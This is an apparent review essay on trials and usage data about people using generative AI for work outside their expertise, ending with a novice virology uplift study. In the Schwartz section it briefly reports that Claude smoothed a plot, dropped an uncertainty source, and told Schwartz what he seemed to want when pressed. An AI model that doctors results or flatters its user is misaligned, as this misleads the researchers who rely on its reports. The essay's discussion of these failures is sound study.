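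Estimates from work records have problems too. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the real gain. People with an agent may choose tasks that suit it, and time saved on a task they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than time saved on work they had to do.

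### Business owners in Kenya

In the trials above, people mostly worked on tasks that somebody had already defined. Running a small business is more open-ended, and the owner has to decide which advice to act on. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a random subset access to a business assistant built on GPT-4 and measured revenues and profits.

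In the published version, Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average. But it made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Owners in the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. This suggests that the more successful owners were better at picking out what would work for their business.

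Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the effort and expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers when someone else carries this burden or when the output is reliably good, and that it can widen the gap when users have to judge the output themselves. Both the customer-support and the Kenyan results fit this argument, although the studies differ in many other ways.

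In their own study, a tutor, rather than the students, checked AI-generated study materials for half of a first-year economics course. They compared the results with those from the other half of the course and from the previous year's students, and estimated a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50. About three-quarters of that gain was among the lowest-scoring fifth. But no group received unchecked materials, so the study can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of having extra materials.

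### Why a junior is not an outsider

All the workers and business owners in these studies knew something about the work they did. Newly hired support agents deal with the company's customers every day. Boston Consulting Group accepts about 1% of applicants, so even the consultants in the bottom half were highly selected. The programmer who was new to Git hooks could still run the code and see whether it worked. An outsider may start with a score no higher than a junior's and also be unable to describe the task properly or recognise a wrong answer.

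A junior's gain does not reliably predict an outsider's. Suppose an outsider in the invented example gets 10% right alone and, like the junior, picks at random when he and the model disagree. With a model that is right 90% of the time, he would get 50% right, a gain of 40 points compared with the junior's 25. But if he leaves out important facts, as many people did in the Oxford trial, and the model is then right only 30% of the time, he would get 20% right, a gain of 10 points. His gain therefore depends on how well he can describe a problem he doesn't understand.

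## What professionals gain when they do another profession's work

People already use chatbots for work that belongs to other professions. OpenAI analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages and found that 43.5% of the job-specific queries involved a profession other than the user's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs*. Users reviewed contracts, analysed data and fixed websites. The messages don't show how well the users did this work.

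### Consultants doing data science

In March and April 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with GPT-4 in which they gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) work that the firm would normally give to a data scientist. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) describes the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to two groups. The treatment group got ChatGPT and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group got training of the same length in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Because both groups had training, the difference between them is less likely to come from the training alone. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

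- Coding: write Python code to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the five top customers.
- Statistics: correct a flawed analysis plan of the kind a chatbot might produce, interpret graphs and work out probabilities.
- Prediction: use past international football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

Data scientists at BCG designed the tasks with OpenAI researchers so that GPT-4 would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong on its own. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to provide an expert baseline.

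The researchers assigned 986 consultants to a group, 573 began the experiment, and the main results come from the 487 who submitted work for both tasks. Losing half the sample could have made the groups incomparable, but similar numbers finished in each: 260 of the 493 consultants assigned to AI and 227 of the 493 in the control group. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier preprint of the study by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, checks how much the extra finishers in the AI group could have distorted the results. It puts the gain on coding between 47 and 56 percentage points, close to the main estimate of 49.

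The table gives each group's average distance from the data scientists, in percentage points.

| | Control group | AI group | Gain from AI | Share of expert gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 78% |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 62% |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | 40% |

The version with the journal's title reports the same three gains. The preprint gives the gain in prediction as 18 points in its abstract but 17 in its detailed results. Consultants with AI were about 9 minutes faster on coding and 14 minutes faster on prediction. They saved no time on statistics, where the researchers had told everyone not to paste the questions into ChatGPT or Google.

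The large gain on coding depends on how the researchers scored the task. They had planned to mark each answer right or wrong, but only 5 of the 167 consultants who submitted the task with AI got it completely right, and none of the 133 without AI did. So they switched to counting how many of ten steps each person did correctly, weighted by difficulty. Uplift was 49 percentage points on this measure and 3 on the original one. The step count is more informative about how far people got, but a manager who needs the correct list of customers can't do much with code that goes wrong at step nine, especially if the person who wrote it can't tell that it's wrong.

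The comparison with data scientists also changed between versions. In the preprint, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with AI did as well as the data scientists on coding. In the later version's abstract, they deny that the consultants performed as well as the experts. The earlier claim was based on the 14-point gap being statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the preprint's standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points behind the data scientists to 2 points ahead, which is far too wide to establish that the groups were equal.

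The remaining gap on prediction may look bigger than it was. The task had no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far each consultant's answer was from the nearest data scientist's answer. All 44 data scientists automatically got a perfect score because each one's nearest answer was their own, but another data scientist probably wouldn't have scored perfectly.

It is also unclear how much the consultants added to what GPT-4 could do alone. BCG's own account of the trial, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), describes the consultants as gaining capabilities beyond what either they or the model had alone. That seems right for the five consultants with perfect coding scores, since GPT-4 couldn't produce a correct answer by itself. Judging whether it holds for the others would require scoring GPT-4 alone on the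 same ten steps, because a model can get most of the steps right and still get the final answer wrong. Current models might complete all three tasks unaided. If so, repeating the trial would mostly measure whether consultants pass on the model's work without making it worse.

### What the consultants already knew

BCG's consultants had some background relevant to data science. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics, but the rest could code to some extent. According to Sack and colleagues, most consultants are expected to know how to clean data and often do it with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like. The researchers also gave them written guidelines for handling missing and duplicate data, to test whether they could write working code rather than whether they knew what the code should do. Many participants in the Oxford trial had failed at describing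 the problem, but the BCG task supplied much of that description.

Prior coding skill affected the gains differently on each task. These are the gains from AI in the preprint, in percentage points, grouped by how the consultants rated their own coding before the trial:

| | Had never coded | Knew the basics | Could code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55 | 42 | 51 |
| Statistics | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Prediction | 9 | 14 | 27 |

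On statistics, people who had never coded gained most, perhaps because they had the most room to improve. On prediction they gained least, 9 points compared with 27 for consultants who could code, perhaps because people need some skill to direct the model. But both the 9-point gain and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. With AI, the consultants who could code came within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics but were still 20 points behind on prediction.

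Sack and colleagues suggest that consultants had trouble with prediction because GPT-4 tended to get the goal wrong when they pasted in the whole task without breaking it into parts. Consultants with AI were more likely to be misled on this task than those without it, but they were also 15 percentage points more likely to choose a machine-learning method and apply it properly, and they did better on average. Sack and colleagues suspect that coding teaches people to split a problem into pieces they can check, since coders with AI also did better on the statistics task, which involved no code. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations, because coding skill was not randomly assigned and people who can code have probably also studied more statistics.

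### Marketers and technologists writing articles

BCG's trial compared people from one profession with data scientists, so it can't show what happens as the distance between professions grows. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at a large British firm by comparing people whose job included the task with outsiders from a nearby profession and a distant one. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, identifies the firm as IG Group, a derivatives trader, and reports that 78 of its workers took part.

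Participants had to outline an article and then write it, which was ordinary work for IG's web analysts. The marketers came from a near field, because they were used to writing for customers, and the technologists, such as software developers, came from a far one. The researchers randomly assigned people in all three groups to work with or without a custom-built AI tool.

With AI, the marketers and the technologists both produced outlines as good as the web analysts'. When they wrote full articles with AI, only the marketers caught up with the web analysts. Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops meaningfully narrowing the gap between outsiders and insiders. Where it lies depends on how far apart the professions are and on the kind of task.

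Part of the trouble was that outsiders made good AI drafts worse by editing them. An invented example shows how this can happen even to someone who tries hard. Suppose an AI draft has 20 passages, of which 16 are good and 4 are weak. A web analyst spots the 4 weak passages, rewrites them and gets 3 right, so the finished article has 19 good passages. A software developer can't tell which passages are weak, so he rewrites 10 at random, 8 of them good and 2 of them weak, and gets 4 of the 10 right. His article has 12 good passages, compared with 16 in the unedited draft, and the more passages he rewrites this way, the fewer good ones he is left with.

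The same weakness made the Oxford participants pass over correct diagnoses. But advising outsiders not to edit the draft would help only if it were reliably good, because they would also leave in every mistake.

The results from IG and BCG seem to conflict. At IG, outsiders did better at planning an article than at carrying out the plan. At BCG, they did best at coding, where the task included a plan, and worst at prediction, where they had to choose their own method. This may be because outsiders do well when they can recognise a good result. An outline is short, so a reader can quickly see whether it covers the subject. A table of customers looks wrong if half the names are missing. Outsiders would find it much harder to see that an article has the wrong tone for its readers, or that a model of football matches measures the wrong thing. Neither trial tested this explanation directly.

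The IG result is also less secure than BCG's because so few people took part. If the 78 workers were spread evenly over three professions and two conditions, there would be 13 in each combination. Comparing two groups of 13 reliably detects only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). So the marketers may still have been moderately worse than the web analysts. Knowledge distance is also hard to separate from other differences between marketers and technologists, because the study had only one near profession and one far one. For example, marketers write for the public much more than software developers do. A study with several professions at each distance could test whether distance matters beyond practice at writing.

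### Knowledge of the field or skill with AI

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that what outsiders can achieve with AI is limited by their skill in using it, not by their knowledge of the field. They found that AI helped students on average, but that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The best predictor was what they call AI interaction competence, the ability to ask a model good questions, filter and verify its answers, and refine them over several attempts. Students who had a lot of it gained far more than the average, and those with little gained hardly anything or did worse. If Anand and Idan are right, a company could train outsiders to use AI, whereas if field knowledge were the limit, it should give them easy tasks or an expert to check their work.

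The 179 participants were students at Texas A&M University, mostly undergraduates in engineering. They took a test of what they already knew, then spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos and other people. All of them then took an exam and could bring a page of notes.

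This is weaker evidence against the importance of domain knowledge than it appears, mainly because the students were using language models to learn about language models. Someone good at using ChatGPT probably already knows that it makes things up and responds differently to different prompts, and the first test included questions on both. So skill with AI was partly knowledge of the field. The students also rated their own skill in a survey before the experiment, and those who rated themselves highly may have been more interested in the subject or more confident in general.

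The students' prior knowledge also varied little. Engineering students differ in how much machine learning they have studied, but most know the mathematics behind it. A finding that prior knowledge makes little difference within such a group may not hold when the gap is as wide as that between a software developer and a web analyst. Anand and Idan also measured what students learned from AI, while the trials at BCG and IG measured the work people produced with it.

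Another of their results even suggests that knowledge of the field matters. They gave some of the novices a conceptual map, which listed the essential topics and the order in which to study them, and this made the novices' results less uneven. The map gave them an expert's knowledge of what there is to learn, but it didn't teach them to question a model.

Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff short training in using AI, but none of their experimental groups got any. The other variations they tried were an extra hour of study a day and working with other students. The evidence from BCG on brief training is not encouraging. All the AI users in Wiles and colleagues' trial received some but were still well behind on prediction, and the prompting guide in BCG's earlier trial didn't help on the brand case.

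Using a model for an afternoon doesn't seem to teach people when to trust it, either. Before and after the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of a series of problems. The two groups were about equally confident beforehand. Afterwards, they saw seven problems, of which GPT-4 could solve three. For each of the four it couldn't solve, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, the control group put its chances at between 65% and 75%, which was far too high. The consultants who had used GPT-4 put them 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

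This probably happened because the consultants had just watched GPT-4 help them with work they couldn't do themselves. They could not easily notice its mistakes, and they generalised from an impressive experience to quite different problems. Their confidence rose on problems GPT-4 failed and also on one of the three it could solve, so they had become more optimistic about the model without getting better at telling its strengths from its weaknesses. In this trial the optimism probably did them little harm. Consultants who were overconfident at the start still gained a lot from AI, though perhaps slightly less than the others.

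Skill with AI and knowledge of the field are also hard to separate in principle. Anand and Idan's definition includes verifying the model's answers, and verifying an answer about tax law takes some knowledge of tax law, or at least of where to look it up. Some checks work in any field, such as asking for sources, trying the same question twice and testing code on a small example. A trial could settle how much these habits help by randomly assigning outsiders at different knowledge distances to use AI with or without substantial training in checking it. If training helped the distant outsiders as much as the near ones, skill with AI would be the main limit, but if the distant outsiders stayed behind, Vendraminelli and colleagues would be right about the wall.

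### What people can do afterwards without AI

A consultant who produces good code with ChatGPT hasn't necessarily learned to code. Assisted performance (what people achieve while they have AI) and learned skill (what they can do later without it) can each rise without the other. AI's effect on learned skill is the difference between the unaided scores of people who had used AI and people who had not.

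The BCG consultants performed better only while they were using AI. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked both groups five technical questions, such as how to filter rows in Python, which they had to answer without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used AI did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it.

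But these results don't show that AI stopped anyone from learning. According to Sack and colleagues, people who had done the coding task scored the same on the test as people who hadn't, so nobody seems to have learned much from 90 minutes of data science, with or without AI. Consultants who had never coded and had no AI often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few entries, so they had little to learn from. Nobody had told the participants there would be a test. The test was also a crude measure, with only five questions, and 91% of the control group already got the one on probability right.

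Two other trials reached different results, one more favourable to AI and one less.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, run between September and November 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A random subset had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The task required no specialist knowledge, so it resembles another profession's work only in being unfamiliar.

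AI raised the scores of people with less education by 1.24 standard deviations and those of people with more education by 0.83. The more educated group's lead shrank from 0.55 without AI to 0.14 with it. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Among less educated people, those who had used AI earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated people, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

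A trial that Anthropic published in January 2026 found a loss instead. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers had to use Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code for them. On a quiz about the ideas they had just used, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic's summary gives it as "17% lower". The largest difference was on debugging, the skill an engineer needs to catch a model's mistakes. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

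| | Wiles and colleagues | Cruces and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Consultants, mostly with little or no coding | Adults with varied education | Engineers who used Python every week |
| Main task | Data science | A self-contained business problem | Coding with an unfamiliar library |
| Told about the later questions? | No | Yes, and paid partly for their answers | Yes |
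| Unaided questions | General data science | The same business problem | The ideas behind the code |
| Effect of earlier AI use | None detected | Small gain for the less educated | 17 points lower |

Differences in the unaided questions probably explain part of the disagreement. Cruces and colleagues asked people to recall the case they had just worked on and explain its root cause. Someone could do that after reading a good explanation from the assistant and still be unable to solve a different case. Cruces and colleagues treat their questions as a check on whether people had merely handed the work to the assistant, rather than as a general test of skill. Wiles and colleagues asked about general principles, which are harder to pick up from one task.

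The control groups differed in how much they could learn. The engineers in Anthropic's trial already knew Python, and they had starter code and a short explanation of the library. Those without AI had to fix more errors, which Anthropic suspects is how they learned to debug. A consultant who has never written code may just get stuck without AI. AI can only take away learning that would otherwise have happened, so it probably reduces learning more for people who are close enough to the field to learn by struggling. No trial has yet compared the two kinds of people on the same task.

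How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. Among Anthropic's engineers, the four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. In Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task however much effort they put in themselves, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had put in a lot. Both patterns could have other causes, since people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to understand the problem may have learned more anyway.

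A Russian press report, myweekend.ru's *10 минут с ИИ делают людей менее упорными*, describes similar evidence with a newer model. In three experiments, more than 1,200 people did arithmetic and reading exercises, some of them using GPT-5 for about ten minutes. When the researchers took it away, those people did worse and gave up more often than the ones who had never had it. The drop was largest among people who had asked for ready-made answers, while those who had asked for hints were almost unaffected. Most adults can do these exercises, so the cause may have been a loss of effort rather than a failure to learn something new.

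All of these trials tested people within minutes or hours of using AI, so they can't show what happens to somebody who does another profession's work every week for a year. Wiles and colleagues expect practice to change the result, and it could do so in either direction. A marketer who analyses sales data with AI every Monday might gradually learn what a sensible result looks like, or might never need to. If she only wants the analysis, a gain that disappears without ChatGPT is still useful while she has ChatGPT. Her dependence on it is a bigger problem for a company that hopes to make her an analyst, because she would then have to notice when the model was wrong.

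## Scientists using AI outside their own discipline

A scientist who moves into another discipline is better prepared than most outsiders. A physicist who takes up forest ecology already knows calculus, statistics and programming. She is also used to plotting her data, testing a method on a case with a known answer, and looking for ways a result could be wrong. But she doesn't know which questions ecologists want answered, which they have already answered, or which results should make her suspicious.

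Suppose a physicist analyses 10,000 tree records and finds that the death rate halved in 2009. Her training will lead her to plot the data and check that the drop isn't due to chance. An ecologist might remember that 2009 was the year the survey team stopped counting saplings, which die more often than big trees. The physicist could work this out from the records too, but only if she thought to look at the trees' sizes.

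A language model might help a scientist from another field find out what she is missing when she works on ecology, since its training covered the literature of both fields. But she would have to judge its answers about ecology without knowing much ecology.

### A physicist in 18 fields

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, describes using Claude for research outside his own discipline in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. He looked for problems that suited Claude, whatever their field, instead of treating it like a human collaborator. According to NDTV Profit, he reports 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. They include a model of the life histories of forest trees, an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

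A physicist can contribute to so many fields because the same mathematics turns up in all of them. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, gives the example of Bayesian evidence, which scientists use to compare competing explanations of their data. It is the probability of the data under one explanation, averaged over every value that the explanation's unknown quantities (θ) could take:

evidence = ∫ P(data | θ) × P(θ) dθ

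Here P(θ) is how plausible each value was before anyone saw the data. Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, heads, tails. One explanation is that the coin is biased by an unknown amount, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its evidence is:

∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20

The other explanation is that the coin is fair, which gives the data a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The data are therefore 1.25 times as likely if the coin is fair as under the first explanation.

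Biologists comparing evolutionary trees usually use random sampling to estimate integrals with many unknowns. Physicists meet integrals of the same form when they calculate what happens in particle collisions, and they have developed ways to solve many of them exactly. Schwartz's toolkit, BootLoops, collects programs for these and other exact calculations. Claude decides which programs to run and writes new ones where none exist, but the programs produce all the numbers. Schwartz intends the toolkit to be easy to use even for people who don't fully understand the methods.

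An exact answer is useful only if it changes someone's conclusion. If random sampling had put the biased coin's evidence at 0.0502 instead of 0.05, the fair coin would still have come out ahead by about the same amount. Exactness matters more when two explanations are tied. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* describes a paper that Schwartz prepared with Scott Edwards, an evolutionary biologist. They calculated that two possible patterns of relationship among humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same probability. Sampling could have shown only that the two probabilities were close.

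Outsiders can't easily tell whether a problem is more like the coin or the apes. Schwartz found that the connections Claude made to other fields were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so he worked with specialists to steer the research. NDTV Profit reports that an ecologist told him one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. The mathematics was already precise, and NDTV Profit attributes the improvement to the ecologist's reframing of the question.

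A more accurate model would not have solved this problem. For example, if 95% of a physicist's AI-assisted results in ecology were correct, and 10% of the correct ones interested ecologists, only 9.5% of the results would be worth publishing. A model that never made a mistake would raise this to 10%, while an ecologist who doubled the share of interesting questions would raise it to 19%.

### Checking work in an unfamiliar field

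Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends to just agree with it in fields he doesn't know. His earlier work with Claude suggests how many mistakes he might be missing in those fields.

*Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 on a calculation in quantum field theory, his own field. They finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but he had to correct Claude throughout. When plotting the uncertainty band for a prediction, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. It also copied the central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, which made the formula wrong. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude also failed to identify which checks to run, so Schwartz took it through the standard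 ones in his field, and each revealed more mistakes.

A 2025 model made these mistakes, and newer versions may make fewer of them. But a physicist checking a linguistics paper doesn't know linguists' standard checks and may not notice when a formula looks wrong. Schwartz also noticed that Claude gave him the answer he seemed to want when he pressed it for long enough. If a scientist and a model tend to agree with each other, a mistake can easily go uncorrected, even in a long conversation.

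His advice to other scientists, as NDTV Profit summarises it, is to inspect plots themselves, question the conclusions, supply the scientific "taste" and push the model beyond its first answer. The advice is sensible, but most of it works better inside one's own field. The plot that Claude doctored looked the way a physicist would have hoped.

Some checks need much less knowledge of the field, such as comparing the model's work with a test oracle. A test oracle is a trusted source of right answers, such as an established program whose output a new program has to match. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) explains how to use test oracles when Claude works for days on a computing task, even one outside the user's domain. BootLoops includes similar checks. Claude tests new programs on cases with known answers, and some calculations run twice, in programs that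 share no code.

These methods mainly catch errors in calculation. Other parts of a scientific paper are harder for an outsider to check:

| What could be wrong | What an outsider can do | What a specialist adds |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Compare it with a known answer or a second program | Usually little |
| The data | Plot them and look for oddities | Knowledge of how people collected them |
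| The equations | Test their predictions on new data | A sense of what they leave out |
| The claim to be new | Search the literature | Recognising an old result under another name |
| The question | Explain why it seems interesting | Knowing whether anyone in the field needs the answer |

An outsider can also have a second model check the first one's work. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's, and they caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

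How much extra models help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if one error in ten is a kind that none of them recognises, all three will miss at least 10%. An outsider who sees the three models agree may then be more confident than she should be, and the remaining errors are the ones she most needs a specialist to find.

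### What one physicist's experience can show

Although it is one case, Schwartz's account is good evidence that a scientist can use a language model to contribute to distant fields, at least with specialists' help. He has released the toolkit as open-source software, so others can repeat the calculations. He is also frank about Claude's failings, which makes the account more believable.

This example can't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how many papers Schwartz and the same specialists would have written together without it. A physicist who spent three months contacting researchers in 18 fields might have started several useful projects without AI. Most of the actual projects would probably have gone more slowly without Claude because they involved so much programming, but how much more slowly is a guess.

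The specialists' involvement also makes it hard to tell how much Claude helped Schwartz work outside his field. Once an ecologist has reframed the question, the finished paper reflects her knowledge as well as Schwartz's and Claude's. The drafts from before the specialists read them would be better evidence, and Schwartz describes those as often unremarkable.

He is also an unusual outsider, because he has used modern machine learning in his research for about a decade and, as a Harvard professor, can probably get help from specialists. He looked for problems that Claude was good at, but a biologist whose experiment has failed can't swap it for one with a neater mathematical structure. His success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude would do on problems that arise in ordinary research.

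Anthropic makes Claude and published the post, and UA.News describes Schwartz as a visiting researcher there. His account may still be accurate, but a company has more reason to publish successes than failures. The 36 papers are preprints, which authors can release before peer review. The BootLoops paper reports results mainly for integrals from physics. For most other applications it explains how the methods would apply, so the evidence that they are useful in ecology or genetics has to come from the separate preprints.

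### What AI companies' usage data show

Larger studies can show whether many scientists use AI, but not necessarily whether they use it outside their own fields. OpenAI and Google each published such a study in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI studied academic researchers on a plan, launched in July 2026, that gave them free access to its latest models. UA.News summarises the results in *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, combined records of Gemini use with a survey and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures.

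| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | About 15 million Gemini interactions |
| Scientists surveyed | 251 | Over 600 |
| Time saved, by their own estimate | Tasks done nearly twice as fast | Nearly 7 hours a week |
| Checking the output | About 45% had to spend time checking or correcting answers | Substantial demand for verification |

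More than two-thirds of OpenAI's scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, and over half of the average user's messages were about reading and writing. Google's scientists said they put most of the time they saved back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI may therefore speed up the early stages of research and leave scientists waiting for experiments and checks.

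Both samples have limits. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that OpenAI's participants chose to join the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than other scientists. To protect their privacy, software sorted the messages and no person checked the results.

Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that programming for research would have taken almost three times as long without AI. These estimates may be as unreliable as those of the programmers in METR's first trial. They are probably even less reliable for work outside a scientist's own field, because a biologist who has never written a simulation has little idea how long it would take her to write one.

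Researchers need to know both a scientist's discipline and the discipline of each request to separate work inside the scientist's field from work outside it. OpenAI did something similar for workers in general when it estimated how many job-specific queries involved another profession. In its study of scientists, however, it sorted messages by type of task, such as writing or searching for ideas, according to UA.News. Sorting by task puts a statistician's request to analyse data in the same category as one from a historian who has never fitted a regression.

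Codreanu and colleagues used software to pick out the scientific work in Google's anonymous records and sort it by task. None of their four main findings compares scientists working inside their own fields with those working outside them. The closest is that the scientists in the survey reported more insights that cross disciplines. This is encouraging, but Schwartz also had plenty of such insights, and specialists found many of them unremarkable. It would also be useful to survey the people who receive such ideas.

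A third company, Anthropic, has the same kind of data. In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), it analyses 207,000 research sessions to learn how scientists use Claude and why they use it more for some tasks than others.

Even a complete record of which scientists asked AI which questions would not measure how much AI helped them, because it would have no control group. A trial could provide one by randomly assigning scientists to work with or without AI, on tasks in their own disciplines and in fields at various distances from them.

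### More range for each scientist, less for science

Even if AI lets physicists work on forests and word stress, the evidence so far suggests that science as a whole is not covering more topics. An analysis of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that scientists who use AI publish more, while the range of topics under study narrows.

AI can widen the range of topics that individual scientists study while narrowing the range that science as a whole covers. Imagine ten scientists who each study a different topic. With AI, each can handle three topics, but they all choose from the same five popular ones. Each scientist's range has tripled, while the number of topics that anyone studies has halved. The narrowing therefore doesn't refute the gains that individual scientists report, but those gains don't show that science as a whole is better off, since a neglected topic may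 turn out to be important.

The analysis doesn't show that using AI reduces a scientist's own range, and it can't easily show that AI caused the narrowing. Early adopters may already work on topics that are popular or have a lot of data, where the tools are most useful. Separating these explanations would require knowing what the same scientists would have studied without AI.

There are some signs that AI itself helps push research towards popular or safer topics. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that searching for ideas with AI could focus research on popular topics, and OpenAI raised the same concern in its report. The scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. BootLoops tends to rely on older and frequently cited research, which may limit the problems it finds. Specialists can partly correct for this because they know which topics their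 colleagues have already studied thoroughly. A newcomer to the field is more likely to mistake a well-studied idea for a new one.

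## Novices answering biology questions with AI

Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI helped people answer virology questions. The participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film, so most lacked the scientific training that a physicist moving into ecology would have. Unlike the AI companies' usage data, the trial included a control group, and it found large gains from AI on most of its tasks.

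### Two groups of novices and eight sets of tasks

Scale Labs, the research division of the American company Scale AI, ran the trial with SecureBio, a non-profit that develops biology tests for AI models. Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did the programming tasks.

| Set | Participants | Tasks | Time limit for each |
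|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Group of 10 | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Group of 10 | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Group of 10 | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Group of 10 | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Group of 10 | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Group of 10 | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Group of 47 | 3 | 5 hours |
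| Long-Form Virology | Group of 47 | 1, in six parts | 13 hours |

The control group could search the web but not use language models. The treatment group could do both, with a choice of several models from the first half of 2025. They sent the most messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a third of the total. Every half hour, participants in both groups wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they felt they had made no real progress in the last half hour.

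The novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The main result, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), averages over very different gains:

| | Without AI | With AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.309 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.611 | 4.7 |
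| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

AI also helped on a second ABC-Bench task, but everyone in both groups scored zero on the third. On Long-Form Virology, for which everyone had the key scientific paper, the group with AI did better on only one of the six parts.

Web search alone may have helped so little because novices found the available resources hard to understand. One member of the control group wrote that they were far too complex and that a model could have simplified them. The control group's scores hardly rose with more time on a task, while the scores of people with AI rose on most sets. People with AI most often said that explanations of concepts had helped them most (35%), followed by finding information (25%).

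### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test are hard even for specialists. About three dozen leading experts each answered a portion of the test and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar expert score, 21.1%, on the questions without images.

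| | Resources | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI (C) | Web search, up to 90 minutes a question | 5.1% |
| Novices with AI (T) | Web search and several models from early to mid-2025, up to 90 minutes | 27.7% |
| Specialists (E) | Anything except language models and colleagues, 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% |
| Models alone (M), 2026 versions | No human help | 55% to 61% |

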